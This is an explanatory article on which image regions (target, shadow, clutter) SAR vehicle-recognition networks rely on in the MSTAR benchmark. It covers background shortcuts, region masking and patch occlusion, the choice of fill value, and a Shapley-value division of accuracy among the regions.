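# Which image regions SAR target recognition networks use, and how far attribution methods can show it

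## What a SAR vehicle image contains, and what it means for a network to use a region

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground using radio waves. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it flies and records the echoes, which a computer turns into an image. SAR works at night and in almost any weather, which makes it attractive for military surveillance. Automatic target recognition (ATR) means identifying an object in such an image by computer. In this literature the object is usually a single vehicle, and the program is a neural network, which learns from labelled examples to tell vehicle types apart.

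Deep networks now reach about 99% accuracy on the main public benchmark. Radar researchers have known since 2004 that a program can score well on this benchmark by using the ground around the vehicle, which differs between vehicle types. A high score therefore does not show which part of the image a network used. Several families of methods try to identify that part, but they do not always agree. Judging these methods requires knowing what the image contains and what it means for a network to "use" part of it.

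### How the image arises

The resolution of a radar image depends on the length of the antenna. According to NASA's *What is SAR*, a satellite radar with a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground. Synthetic aperture radar instead uses a short antenna that moves along the flight path, and a computer combines its echoes from many positions to imitate a very long antenna.

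One axis of a SAR image runs along the flight path. The other is distance from the radar, which the system calculates from the delay of each echo. Sorting echoes by delay, rather than by direction as a camera sorts light, causes most of the oddities of SAR images.

For recognition work, researchers cut out a small image around each vehicle, called a chip, often 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel has a strength and a phase, and the networks usually receive only the strength. Converting the chip to an ordinary greyscale picture can affect how much a network relies on the background. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used the benchmark's official conversion tool, which brightens the vehicle and some points on the ground, and noted that this contrast enhancement reduced one network's reliance on the background.

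### Target returns, shadow and clutter

Target returns are the bright echoes from the vehicle itself. The Alaska Satellite Facility explains that metal surfaces meeting at an angle send the pulse straight back to the radar, so buildings, bridges and other man-made objects tend to show up as bright spots. A tank in a SAR chip therefore looks like a cluster of bright points with no clear outline, and the cluster changes as the tank turns. An untrained person cannot tell the vehicle types apart in these images.

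The radar shadow is a dark area behind the vehicle that the beam does not reach. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan δ, where δ is the depression angle, the angle of the beam below the horizontal. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of about 9.3 metres at a depression angle of 15 degrees, and about 8.2 metres at 17 degrees. The shadow is in effect a silhouette on the ground. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an analyst who knows the viewing geometry can recover the vehicle's shape and height from it. A network that relies on the shadow therefore relies indirectly on the vehicle.

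Everything else in the chip is clutter, the echoes from the ground and vegetation. The Alaska Satellite Facility's *SAR*, a short guide to reading radar images, gives some rules of thumb: smooth surfaces look black because they reflect the pulse away from the radar, rough ones look brighter because they scatter it in all directions, and rough wet ones look brighter still. Two grass fields that look alike in a photograph can therefore differ in a radar image. The benchmark scenes are all flat grassland, but as Li and colleagues observe, the height, density and water content of the vegetation still alter the clutter. They may change its average brightness and its texture, the arrangement of brighter and darker points.

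A common measure of the brightness difference is the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR). Li and colleagues define it as

SCR = 20 log₁₀ (mean pixel value of the target region / mean pixel value of the clutter region),

in decibels. If the target region is on average four times as bright as the clutter, the SCR is about 12 dB.

### Echoes that land outside the vehicle, and masks that do not fit

To find out which region matters, a researcher needs a mask that labels every pixel as target, shadow or clutter. These masks are less exact than they look, partly because some of the vehicle's echoes appear in the image away from the vehicle's true position.

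One cause is layover. *SpaceNet 6 Multi Sensor All Weather Mapping Dataset* (Shermeyer, 2020) explains that the top of a tall structure appears closer to the sensor than its base because the pulse reaches the top first. For a distant radar, a point at height h shifts towards the radar by h × tan δ along the ground, where δ is the depression angle. At 15 degrees, the top of a 2.5-metre-tall vehicle shifts by about 0.7 metres, a little over twice the benchmark's 30-centimetre resolution. At 60 degrees, which occurs in newer data, the shift exceeds 4 metres.

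The other cause is multipath. A pulse may bounce from the vehicle to the ground, or between two parts of the vehicle, before it returns. The longer path delays the echo, and the radar converts delay into distance, so the echo can appear farther away than the part that produced it, in the shadow or on the ground beyond. Belloni and colleagues note that multipath echoes in the background can carry information about the height of the reflecting parts, and so about the vehicle's three-dimensional structure. A region labeled "clutter" in a mask can therefore contain information about the target, and a network's use of that region is not necessarily a flaw.

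Most region studies take their masks from SARbake, a public set of masks for the main benchmark. Malmgren-Hansen and Nobel-Jørgensen (2015) presented the method behind it in *Convolutional neural networks for SAR image segmentation*, as a replacement for slow labelling by hand. They convert 3D computer models of the vehicle and the scene into a label for every pixel. This avoids guessing where a blurred edge lies, but the labels describe the model rather than the measured echoes. Li and colleagues, who use SARbake as their reference, say that some of its masks do not completely match the image.

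Vehicles are small at this resolution, so a small error in the mask can have a large effect. A vehicle of 7 by 3 metres spans about 23 by 10 resolution cells, and a mask that is one cell too tight on every side excludes more than a quarter of its area. A careful mask can allow for layover, which is in principle predictable from a 3D model. Multipath is harder to allow for because it depends on the ground as well as the vehicle.

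If a researcher blacks out a vehicle with an accurate mask, the hole keeps the vehicle's shape, and a network could identify the vehicle type from that shape. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) avoids this by covering every vehicle with a square of the same size, but the square also covers nearby ground and part of the shadow. According to Belloni and colleagues, SARbake does not extend to the benchmark's harder test conditions, so region studies that use its masks mostly use the easy condition.

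### The benchmark and its background

That benchmark is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Sandia National Laboratory collected the data in the 1990s for the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA. The public set that researchers normally use has ten vehicle types: the T62 and T72 tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles (BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70), the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU23/4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The radar used a wavelength of about 3 cm and imaged each vehicle from all sides in steps of about one degree.

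In the standard test, called the standard operating condition, a network trains on chips taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on chips taken at 15 degrees. With all vehicle variants included, there are 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips. Not every published score comes from this exact test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) counted more than 17 versions of it in their survey of work on MSTAR, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*.

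Two degrees is a small change, so the training and test chips show the vehicles from almost the same height. The ground around a vehicle is also much the same in both sets, but it differs between vehicle types. This creates a background correlation, in which the clutter predicts the vehicle type even though a T72 need not stand on any particular kind of ground. Li and colleagues showed part of this correlation by computing the SCR for each class. The values differ between classes, and the pattern in the training set recurs in the test set. A network that learns to identify vehicles by this brightness ratio will therefore improve its accuracy on both sets. Machine learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut, because it predicts the class within the dataset but has no lasting connection with the vehicle.

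Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods reached high scores by using clutter that the training and test images had in common. According to Shaya's summary, they also warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. This work predates the spread of deep learning in the field, so the problem lies in the data and is not specific to neural networks. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) also noted in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, which introduced their own dataset, that some methods had classified MSTAR chips well even with the targets hidden. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list background correlation among MSTAR's major flaws. They add that the usual remedy, cropping the chip closer to the vehicle, is unreliable because researchers crop to different sizes and the crop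 may still contain background.

Some contributions from the clutter region may not be shortcuts, because multipath puts vehicle echoes there too. Distance from the vehicle helps to distinguish the two cases. Shaya trained a network on only a 16-pixel frame at the edge of each MSTAR chip, and it still classified 73.3% of the test chips correctly, against 10% for guessing. That much information so far from the vehicle is unlikely to come from multipath and more plausibly comes from the ground.

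The SAMPLE dataset pairs measured MSTAR chips of ten vehicle types with simulated chips. The simulations use computer models of the vehicles that were adjusted, down to doors and hatches, to match photographs from the original collection. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* reports that the measured and simulated vehicles agree well, but that the simulation assumes flat, empty ground and the backgrounds differ visibly.

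ATRNet-STAR is a newer and much larger dataset, with 40 civilian vehicle types, four depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees, and five scenes. One of its official tests splits the chips randomly into training and test sets. Another uses two simple scenes for training and three cluttered ones for testing, so a network cannot benefit from having trained on the same ground.

### From chip to class score

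Nearly all the networks in this literature are convolutional. They slide small filters over the chip, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a bright point beside a dark edge. The responses of one filter at all positions form a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where the pattern occurs and how strongly. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps of earlier ones and respond to more complex patterns. The grids also usually become coarser, so one cell in a late feature map may correspond to a large patch of the original chip.

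At the end, the network computes one number for each vehicle type, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. The vehicle type with the highest score is the network's answer.

Whether a study tracks scores or probabilities can change how important a region appears. Suppose a chip gets scores of 10 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bulldozer". The probability of "tank" is 99.95%. If hiding a region lowers the tank score from 10 to 7, the probability is still 99.1%, and anyone who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the region hardly matters. Li and colleagues use the correct class's score before softmax. Accuracy is less sensitive than either measure because it changes only when another class overtakes the correct one.

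### Three questions about a region

"The network uses the clutter" can mean at least three things, and papers on the subject easily shift between these meanings.

The claim that a network uses clutter may mean that the clutter region alone contains enough information to predict the vehicle type. To test this with a retraining control, an experimenter blanks out everything else in both the training and test images and trains a new network on what remains. The new network's accuracy is a lower limit on how well the clutter predicts vehicle type, because a better network might extract more information. The result describes the dataset and does not show what a network trained on whole chips has learned.

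The statement may instead concern dependence, meaning that the output of one particular trained network changes when the clutter changes. To test this, the experimenter keeps the network fixed, replaces the clutter pixels with a baseline value that stands for "nothing here", and records the change in score or accuracy. The result depends on the baseline. Zero is the common choice, but it is not neutral, because it looks like shadow in a SAR chip. The altered chip may also be unlike anything in the training data, and part of any drop in score or accuracy can come from that difference rather than from the missing information.

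Often, though, the evidence is an attribution map, or heatmap, which gives each pixel or region a number for its share in the decision. The clutter's share is the sum of the numbers inside the clutter mask divided by the total. This shows how much the network uses clutter only if the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what the output depends on. Region size also distorts the share, because clutter makes up most of a chip and even a map with no pattern would put most of its weight there.

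An example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose a dataset has two equally sized classes, tanks and trucks. All the tanks stand on dry ground with dark clutter, and all the trucks stand on wet ground with bright clutter. Each tank also has a turret that gives a strong echo. A network trained on whole chips happens to rely only on the turret echo.

A new network that sees only the clutter will reach 100% accuracy, because dark clutter always means a tank, so the clutter holds complete information about the class. If neutral grey replaces the clutter in the test chips, the original network's accuracy stays at 100% because the turret echo is still there, so that network does not depend on the clutter. A heatmap from a late layer whose feature maps have only 4 by 4 cells correctly highlights the one cell that contains the turret. Stretched over the 128-by-128 chip, that cell covers 32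 by 32 pixels, and perhaps half of them show the ground beside the tank, in which case the heatmap assigns 50% of its weight to the clutter. The three procedures give different results for the same region in the same dataset, even though each is carried out correctly.

A different training run might produce a harder case, a network that outputs "tank" if the image contains either a turret echo or dark ground. Hiding the tank or the ground clutter alone would then leave the output unchanged, and only hiding both would change it. Interventions on one region at a time can therefore miss a working shortcut, which is a reason to test the regions in combination.

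Real results diverge in a similar way. When Belloni and colleagues blacked out the clutter for a network trained on whole MSTAR chips, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Shaya trained a network on only the central square of each chip, with the rest blank, and it reached 98.5%. The two figures measure different things, so they are not competing estimates of how much the background matters. Shaya's result shows that the central square holds nearly all the information the test requires. The drop that Belloni and colleagues measured suggests that a network may still come to depend on the wider background if it is present during training. However, some of that drop may be due to the black fill, and their masks also remove a margin of clutter that Shaya's square keeps.

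## Hiding regions and patches from a trained network

The fall in accuracy from 98% to 33% after blacking out the clutter comes from a larger experiment by Belloni and colleagues. They hid every combination of target, shadow and clutter from a trained network (region masking), and slid a small black square over the chips to find which parts of each vehicle matter most (patch occlusion). Both procedures test what the network depends on, since the network stays fixed while the chips change. They require no knowledge of the network's inner layers, and the results are ordinary accuracy figures. The hard part is choosing what to replace the hidden pixels with.

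### Region masking

Belloni and colleagues used AlexNet, a fairly simple convolutional network for classifying photographs. They took a version already trained on photographs, gave it a new last layer with one output for each of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, and continued training it on whole MSTAR chips. To vary the training images (data augmentation), they shifted the vehicles by random amounts. The trained network classified 98.17% of the normal test chips correctly.

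The masking test had four steps:

1. Take the SARbake mask of each test chip.
2. Choose one or more regions and set all their pixels to zero, which is black.
3. Run the network on all the masked chips without training it further.
4. Count the share of correct answers for each vehicle type, then repeat with the next combination of regions.

Keeping or hiding each of the three regions gives eight combinations, and Belloni and colleagues report results for all of them except the entirely black chip. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall for the ten vehicle types, and separately for five types with unusual results: the ZSU23/4 anti-aircraft gun, the D7 bulldozer, two armoured vehicles (BTR70 and BRDM2) and the ZIL131 truck.

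| Hidden | Still visible | All types | ZSU | D7 | BTR70 | BRDM | ZIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full image | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Target | Shadow and clutter | 27 | 4 | 0 | 29 | 88 | 97 |
| Shadow | Target and clutter | 65 | 72 | 15 | 98 | 13 | 74 |
| Clutter | Target and shadow | 33 | 99 | 87 | 5 | 9 | 34 |
| Shadow and clutter | Target alone | 34 | 99 | 88 | 6 | 3 | 36 |
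| Target and clutter | Shadow alone | 16 | 4 | 80 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
| Target and shadow | Clutter alone | 23 | 4 | 0 | 70 | 37 | 97 |

A survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, has a notation that fits this experiment:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).

Here f is the network's output. The regions in the set S keep their original pixels x, and all other regions take their pixels from a reference image x′. In this case the reference image is black and the output of interest is accuracy over the test set. If N stands for all three regions, the effect of hiding region i from a full chip is

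v(N) − v(N without i).

Every figure in the table except v(N), the result for the full chip, could change with a different reference image.

By this measure, hiding the target lowers accuracy by 71 percentage points, hiding the clutter by 65 and hiding the shadow by 33. Belloni and colleagues conclude that the network uses the shadow least. The three losses add up to 169 points, more than the 98 available, so they are not shares of the accuracy. They overlap because the network often fails unless the target and the clutter are both present. With only those two visible, it reaches 65%, compared with 34% for the target alone and 23% for the clutter alone. The 2S1 howitzer is an extreme case, with 97% for target and clutter together, 3% for the target alone and 8% for the clutter alone. How much a region appears to matter therefore depends on what else is visible, which is the reason for using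 Shapley values, covered in the next section.

### Telling classes and default answers

Accuracy varies widely between vehicle types, which the averages don't show. The ZSU scores 99% on the target alone and 4% whenever the target is missing, as expected if the network recognises the vehicle itself. The D7 scores 80% on its shadow alone. The BTR70 scores 70% on clutter alone but only 6% on the target alone, which Belloni and colleagues suspect is due to background correlation. The ZIL scores 97% on clutter alone, the same as on the full chip.

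Another possible explanation for the ZIL figure, which the paper raises, is that the network defaults to "ZIL" when the evidence is unclear. A network that labeled every masked chip "ZIL" would score 100% on ZIL without using the clutter. Ruling this out would require counting how often the network labels chips of other vehicles "ZIL", but the published scores include only correct answers.

The same doubt applies to the D7. When the clutter is black, the D7 scores between 80% and 88% regardless of what else is visible. When the clutter is in place but the target or the shadow is black, it scores between 0% and 15%. A chip with only a shadow on a black ground is almost completely dark, so the 80% could come from recognising a bulldozer's shadow or from a tendency to label dark chips "D7". Even the ZSU result is open to question. The network mislabels about two thirds of all chips when only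 the target is visible, and if it labels many of those as ZSU, the score of 99% is weaker evidence that it recognises the ZSU.

Default answers cannot fully explain these results, though. If a network's answers were unrelated to the true vehicle type, its ten class scores would add up to 100%, no matter how it spread those answers. The full set of scores adds up to 227% for clutter alone and 151% for shadow alone, so the network must be getting some class information from both kinds of masked chip. The masked chips also still contain the outline of whatever was removed, so "clutter alone" is clutter around a hole in the shape of a vehicle and its shadow.

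### Patch occlusion

Region masking treats the whole vehicle as one block. To examine parts of the vehicle separately, Belloni and colleagues adapted a method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced for photographs in 2014. The original method moves a blank square across an image to produce a map for that image. Belloni and colleagues combined the results for a group of chips into what they call a classification map.

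To align the vehicles first, they centred each one using its SARbake mask and rotated the chip so that the front pointed right. A second AlexNet, trained on the aligned chips, reached 98.47% accuracy. They then placed a black square of 11 by 11 pixels in the top left corner of every chip in a group, ran the network and recorded the share of correct answers. On a map of the chip, they used that share as the brightness of the 5-by-5-pixel area at the centre of the square. They repeated this in steps of 5 pixels until the square had covered the whole chip. Dark areas on the finished map show where covering the chip reduced accuracy, and white areas show where it did not.

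At MSTAR's resolution the square covers at most about 3.3 metres of ground, so it can hide a turret or a cabin but not a whole vehicle, which is 6 to 10 metres long. The rotation lines up the vehicles but makes their shadows point in different directions, because the radar viewed each vehicle from all sides. A map for one vehicle type can therefore show much about parts of the vehicle but very little about its shadow.

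On the maps for the 2S1, BMP2, T72 and ZSU, the darkest area lies towards the rear of the centre, where the highest part of the vehicle is. On the tanks, this part is the turret. The T62's map does not follow this pattern. The D7's map is dark at the cabin and blade. The front of the vehicle also matters for the 2S1, BTR60, T62 and ZSU.

In the BRDM and BTR70 maps, by contrast, the vehicle is brighter than its surroundings, which means that a black square on the vehicle harms recognition less than one on the ground beside it. Belloni and colleagues conclude that the network recognises these two types from their surroundings (clutter and shadow). Region masking supports this conclusion for the BRDM, which still scores 88% with the target hidden. The result for the BTR70 is less clear, because it scores 70% on clutter alone but only 29% when its shadow is also visible.

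Belloni and colleagues also grouped the chips by vehicle orientation, in five ranges of 72 degrees. In most groups the critical area included the side facing the radar, which sends back the strongest echoes. The raised part towards the rear was critical in all five. Belloni and colleagues used an automatic threshold to draw a contour around the darkest part of each map. Where the threshold would have kept more than half the map, they outlined the darkest 10% instead. Every map therefore has a critical area, even if accuracy hardly varies across it, so the contours are best read together with the brightness values.

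In a separate analysis of the network from the region test, Belloni and colleagues listed the 20 filters that responded most strongly to each chip. The lists for different orientations differed up to eight times as much as the lists for random groups of MSTAR chips. The filters had also become sensitive to the vehicle's orientation, although the network was trained only to identify the vehicle type.

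#### Training without augmentation

Belloni and colleagues trained another AlexNet without the random shifts to see how much the maps depend on training. It reached 95.12% accuracy on the aligned chips. Its maps were darker overall, and the critical areas on the vehicles were larger and more blurred. For the 2S1, BRDM, BTR70 and ZIL, the background appeared to matter more than the vehicle.

Belloni and colleagues take this as a sign that augmentation makes a network easier to explain as well as more accurate. They may be right, but a tidier map is not necessarily more faithful. The two networks differ by only about three percentage points on intact chips, so any darkening beyond that reflects how much a black square disrupts each network. The network without augmentation may rely more on the ground, or it may just be more easily disrupted.

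#### Model tanks in a laboratory

The second dataset, the Military Ground Target Dataset (MGTD), contains radar images of model T64, T72 and BMP1 vehicles, each about 1.5 metres long. The training and test images have different laboratory backgrounds, so a network gains nothing by memorising the background. The turret positions also differ between the two sets. Because no segmentation masks exist for MGTD, Belloni and colleagues used it only for patch occlusion and the filter analysis. The network trained with augmentation, which here included artificial radar noise, reached 91.32%, and the one trained without augmentation reached 67.00%.

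The sides that faced the radar were again critical. The network depended on the sides of the BMP1, the centre of the T64, and the front and rear of the T72, rather than generally on the turret as it had on MSTAR. Belloni and colleagues suggest that this is because the model vehicles have round plastic turrets, which return less of the pulse than flat metal ones, and because the radar viewed them from a different height. The importance of turrets on MSTAR may therefore reflect where strong echoes come from in that dataset as much as how the network recognises targets in general.

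The well-trained network relied mainly on the vehicles in this dataset. The network trained without augmentation also used parts of the background in one orientation group, and Belloni and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a correlation or multipath. Occlusion can show that a network's output depends on a patch of ground, but not whether the echoes there came from the vehicle.

### Black fill looks like shadow

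Painting the shadow black changes the chip very little because black fill resembles shadow. Belloni and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the fairly high scores when only the shadow is hidden. The shadow's low rank could therefore be due to the fill as well as to the network.

The table contains three pairs of conditions that differ only in whether the shadow is real or painted black. When the target and clutter are both visible, painting the shadow black lowers accuracy from 98% to 65%. When the target is hidden and the clutter is visible, accuracy falls from 27% to 23%. When the clutter is hidden and the target is visible, accuracy goes from 33% to 34%, and accuracy for each vehicle type changes by at most 8 points.

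That near-equality arises because a dark shadow loses its outline once the clutter around it is black. Hiding the clutter therefore also removes the shadow's shape, so the drop from 98% to 33% cannot be attributed to the clutter alone.

The loss of 33 points on otherwise intact chips is harder to explain. Accuracy falls from 99% to 13% on the BRDM and from 100% to 15% on the D7, although the chips' brightness hardly changes. The shadow region may contain faint multipath echoes that the network uses, or an inaccurate mask may also remove part of the vehicle. The flat patch of zeros may also disturb the network by itself, since a noisy radar image would not normally contain one.

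Black fill also complicates the test of the target, because the blacked-out vehicle merges with the shadow into one larger dark shape. Hiding the shadow as well makes part of this shape only slightly darker, but it raises accuracy from 29% to 70% for the BTR70 and lowers it from 88% to 37% for the BRDM. These swings suggest that small changes to these chips can easily alter the network's answers, so the BTR70's 70% is a poor measure of how much the network depends on clutter when it classifies a normal chip.

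The same problem occurs in flood mapping. Open water is smooth, so it looks dark in SAR images. In *Survey of Perturbation Approaches for Explainable ML*, Schlegel and Hänsch trained a network to mark water in satellite radar images, then covered parts of each image with different fills. Covering water with the average value of water, or with the lowest value in the image statistics, barely changed the network's output. Covering it with the overall average, which is much brighter, made the prediction worse. An analyst who used only dark fills would conclude that the network hardly relies on the water areas.

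In medical imaging, the absence of a structure can be a diagnostic sign. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports that the results of tests that removed image regions varied with the replacement value, and that there was no clear criterion for choosing one. The paper does not treat such tests as a meaningful measure of quality in its setting. A radar shadow is also an absence that carries information. Some gradient methods have the same difficulty because they compare each chip with an entirely black baseline.

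### Lost information or an unfamiliar image

Belloni and colleagues trained their network only on complete chips, so its accuracy on masked chips drops both because information is missing and because masked images differ from the training data.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on ordinary photographs. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit the pattern of black squares better than the original photographs. The predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least important patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the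 subject of the photograph.

This makes a default answer such as ZIL or D7 more plausible, although nobody has shown that MSTAR networks drift in the same way. It also affects comparisons between regions, because hiding the clutter, which fills most of the chip, creates a much stranger image than hiding the vehicle. Some of the 65-point loss could come from that strangeness alone.

The clearest reason for caution in the MSTAR results is the D7, which scores 15% with only its shadow hidden but 88% with the clutter hidden too, even though the network then has less information. The ZSU likewise rises from 72% to 99%. A black shadow surrounded by normal clutter probably pushes the network towards some other class, and hiding the clutter ends that effect. Hiding a region can also raise accuracy if the region contained misleading evidence, but that is less likely here because both types score at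 least 99% on intact chips, where the clutter is visible.

One remedy is to include black patches in training. Jain and colleagues retrained their networks on images with half the patches removed at random, and ResNet-50's predictions then changed far less readily when patches were removed. A SAR researcher could do the same with random patches or whole regions, but this would produce a different network, and training with missing patches may lead it to rely on more of the chip. Retraining controls, which a later section covers, also avoid unfamiliar test images but require studying a new network.

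Shaya cites a comparison between two shadow-only results. Heiligers and Huizing, whose work included training on segmented targets, reported 77.0% accuracy for shadow-only input on MSTAR, while Belloni's AlexNet reached 16% in the region test. The shadow evidently contains far more class information than Belloni's network could use when everything around it was black.

### When either of two cues is enough

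A region can also look unimportant because another region supplies the same answer. Class scores help to work out the earlier example, in which every tank chip contains both a turret echo and dark ground. Suppose the truck score is always 3, so the network answers "tank" when the tank score is above 3. Three networks might combine the cues in different ways, with the following tank scores:

| Hidden from a tank chip | Network that adds the cues | Network that needs either cue | Network that needs both cues |
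|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Turret echo | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Dark ground | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network that adds the cues still classifies the image as "tank" after losing either one, because the remaining score of 4 is more than 3. Its accuracy stays at 100% until both cues are gone, so anyone who hides one region at a time and measures only accuracy will conclude that neither cue matters. Recording the class score avoids this mistake in this case, since the score falls from 8 to 4 when either cue is hidden.

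The network that can rely on either cue still scores 8 when one of them is hidden, so neither appears to matter. For the network that needs both cues, hiding either one removes the entire score, so each appears to be worth all 8 points. The overlapping losses for target and clutter in Belloni's experiment resemble this second pattern.

Belloni and colleagues tested the regions in combination, so their region experiment can reveal redundancy between target, shadow and clutter. Their patch occlusion cannot reveal redundancy because it hides one small square at a time. They recognise this limit when they discuss the ZIL truck, whose map shows no critical area. The ZIL is one of the longest vehicles in the dataset and may have several distinctive parts, any one of which is enough for the network to recognise it.

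Testing squares in combination quickly requires too many tests. On a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, a square of 11 pixels that moves in steps of 5 has about 576 positions, which make roughly 165,000 pairs. Three whole regions have only eight combinations, so region masking can test them all, but in less detail.

Redundancy is especially troublesome for clutter, because a clutter cue can extend over the whole background. One 11-by-11 square covers less than 1% of a chip. If the network uses the average brightness of the ground, hiding one square barely changes that average, and the map will be white almost everywhere. Shaya's results suggest that MSTAR clutter is redundant in this way. Networks trained on the background alone scored 74.9% when only a central square of 64 by 64 pixels was missing, hardly more than the 73.3% they reached with the 16-pixel frame. The ZIL's blank map therefore doesn't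 show that the network recognises the truck itself, and the truck still scores 97% with the entire target hidden.

### Clutter-like noise, borrowed patches and inpainting

Belloni and colleagues suggest filling hidden areas with random values that follow the distribution of the clutter. This would test the shadow more fairly, because black fill leaves a dark silhouette where the shadow was, whereas clutter-like noise would resemble open ground. It would also prevent a hidden vehicle from merging with its shadow. The large flat areas of zeros would be gone, but a chip with the shadow hidden would still be physically odd, since vehicles cast shadows under normal viewing conditions.

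Clutter-like noise is less suitable for hiding the clutter itself. If the noise has the same average brightness as the original ground, it preserves one of the cues the test should remove. If it comes from the ground around another vehicle type, it may supply that type's cue and push the network towards a wrong answer. Noise based on all classes together does not deliberately favour one, but its brightness will still be closer to some classes than to others. Independent random values would also destroy the texture of the ground, so accuracy could fall because the texture is missing or because the noise is unnatural.

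Li and colleagues chose a different kind of noise because they considered zero too close to the dark shadow. They took the absolute values of random numbers from a normal distribution, with settings that made the noise differ from target, shadow and clutter. This allows a fairer test of the shadow, but it fills the hidden area with values foreign to all three regions. Li and colleagues also note that filling the whole chip with zeros or noise does not guarantee a score of zero for every class. Such a chip can therefore score higher for some vehicle types than for others.

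Schlegel and Hänsch's follow-up, *On Perturbation-Based XAI for Flood Detection from SAR Images*, tried several more natural fills on their flood images: noise with the statistics of the surrounding pixels, shuffled original pixels, and patches from other images. They averaged ten versions of each fill to limit the effect of chance, but the results still depended on which fill they used. Patches from other images consisted mostly of land, so they harmed the prediction when they covered water and had little effect on land. Noise modelled on water harmed the prediction on land and had little effect on water. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that the method cannot show whether an output changes because the old values are missing or because the new ones add something.

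Neutral fills have been hard to find for photographs too. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, judged fills by how much they reduced the network's class scores and how far they moved the image away from normal data, as measured inside the network. None of the common fills did well on both. Fills that removed more information also made the images less natural. For most fills, the network still confidently predicted a class when the image consisted only of fill. The same check on an MSTAR network would take a few seconds and show directly whether the network classifies an all-black chip as ZIL or D7.

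Inpainting uses a generative model to fill a gap with plausible content. In a SAR chip, it could replace a vehicle with grassland that has realistic texture and no visible edge. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used this approach on photographs to avoid unnatural test images. It limited changes to between 10% and 50% of the image, because the model often filled larger gaps with another object. That limit would rule out hiding the clutter in a SAR chip, because the clutter covers far more than half the image.

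*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and AI models describe scenes, warns that an inpainting model fills a removed region according to what it has learned and may also alter other parts of the image. The paper's main result still held when the experiment was repeated with a very different inpainting model. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares several ways of removing image content but leaves out inpainting because its behaviour depends on the model. It also rejects black as a neutral choice because black pixels still carry information.

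An inpainting model trained on MSTAR's own chips could also learn which ground goes with which vehicle. When replacing the clutter around a T72, it might paint the kind of ground on which T72s stand in the dataset, restoring the shortcut the test was meant to remove. A model trained on radar images from other places would be safer if it matched MSTAR's graininess and resolution closely enough not to introduce a new difference.

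## Dividing the class score among target, shadow and clutter

The accuracy losses in Belloni's masking experiment overlap, so they cannot serve as each region's share. The Shapley value avoids this double counting. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average of what that player adds over every order in which the group could assemble. For a radar chip, the players are the regions, and the winnings are the class score or the accuracy.

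### The formula for three regions

As before, v(S) is the output when the regions in the set S keep their original pixels and all others take baseline values. With n regions in total, the Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of regions that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The second bracket is the gain from adding region i to S.

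Three regions have eight combinations. With T for target, Sh for shadow, C for clutter and ∅ for a chip with everything hidden, the target's value is

φ(T) = ⅓ [v(T) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(T,Sh) − v(Sh)] + ⅙ [v(T,C) − v(C)] + ⅓ [v(T,Sh,C) − v(Sh,C)].

Belloni and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, but their accuracy figures supply all but one of the eight numbers needed, the accuracy on entirely black chips. With ten target types, 10% is a reasonable assumption, because a network gives every black chip the same answer and is right only for chips of that type. The table shows how many percentage points each region adds to raise accuracy from 10% to 98%.

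| Order in which the regions appear | Target | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, shadow, clutter | 24 | −1 | 65 |
| Target, clutter, shadow | 24 | 33 | 31 |
| Shadow, target, clutter | 17 | 6 | 65 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 71 | 6 | 11 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 42 | 33 | 13 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 71 | 4 | 13 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 41.5 | 13.5 | 33.0 |

The averages add up to 88 points, the gain from 10% to 98%. The target accounts for 47% of that gain, the clutter for 38% and the shadow for 15%. A wrong guess about the black chips would shift all three values by the same amount, so their order would not change.

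The clutter column ranges from 11 to 65, so its average of 33 does not predict how much accuracy the network would lose in a particular test. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, and studies that divide the class score can detect smaller effects.

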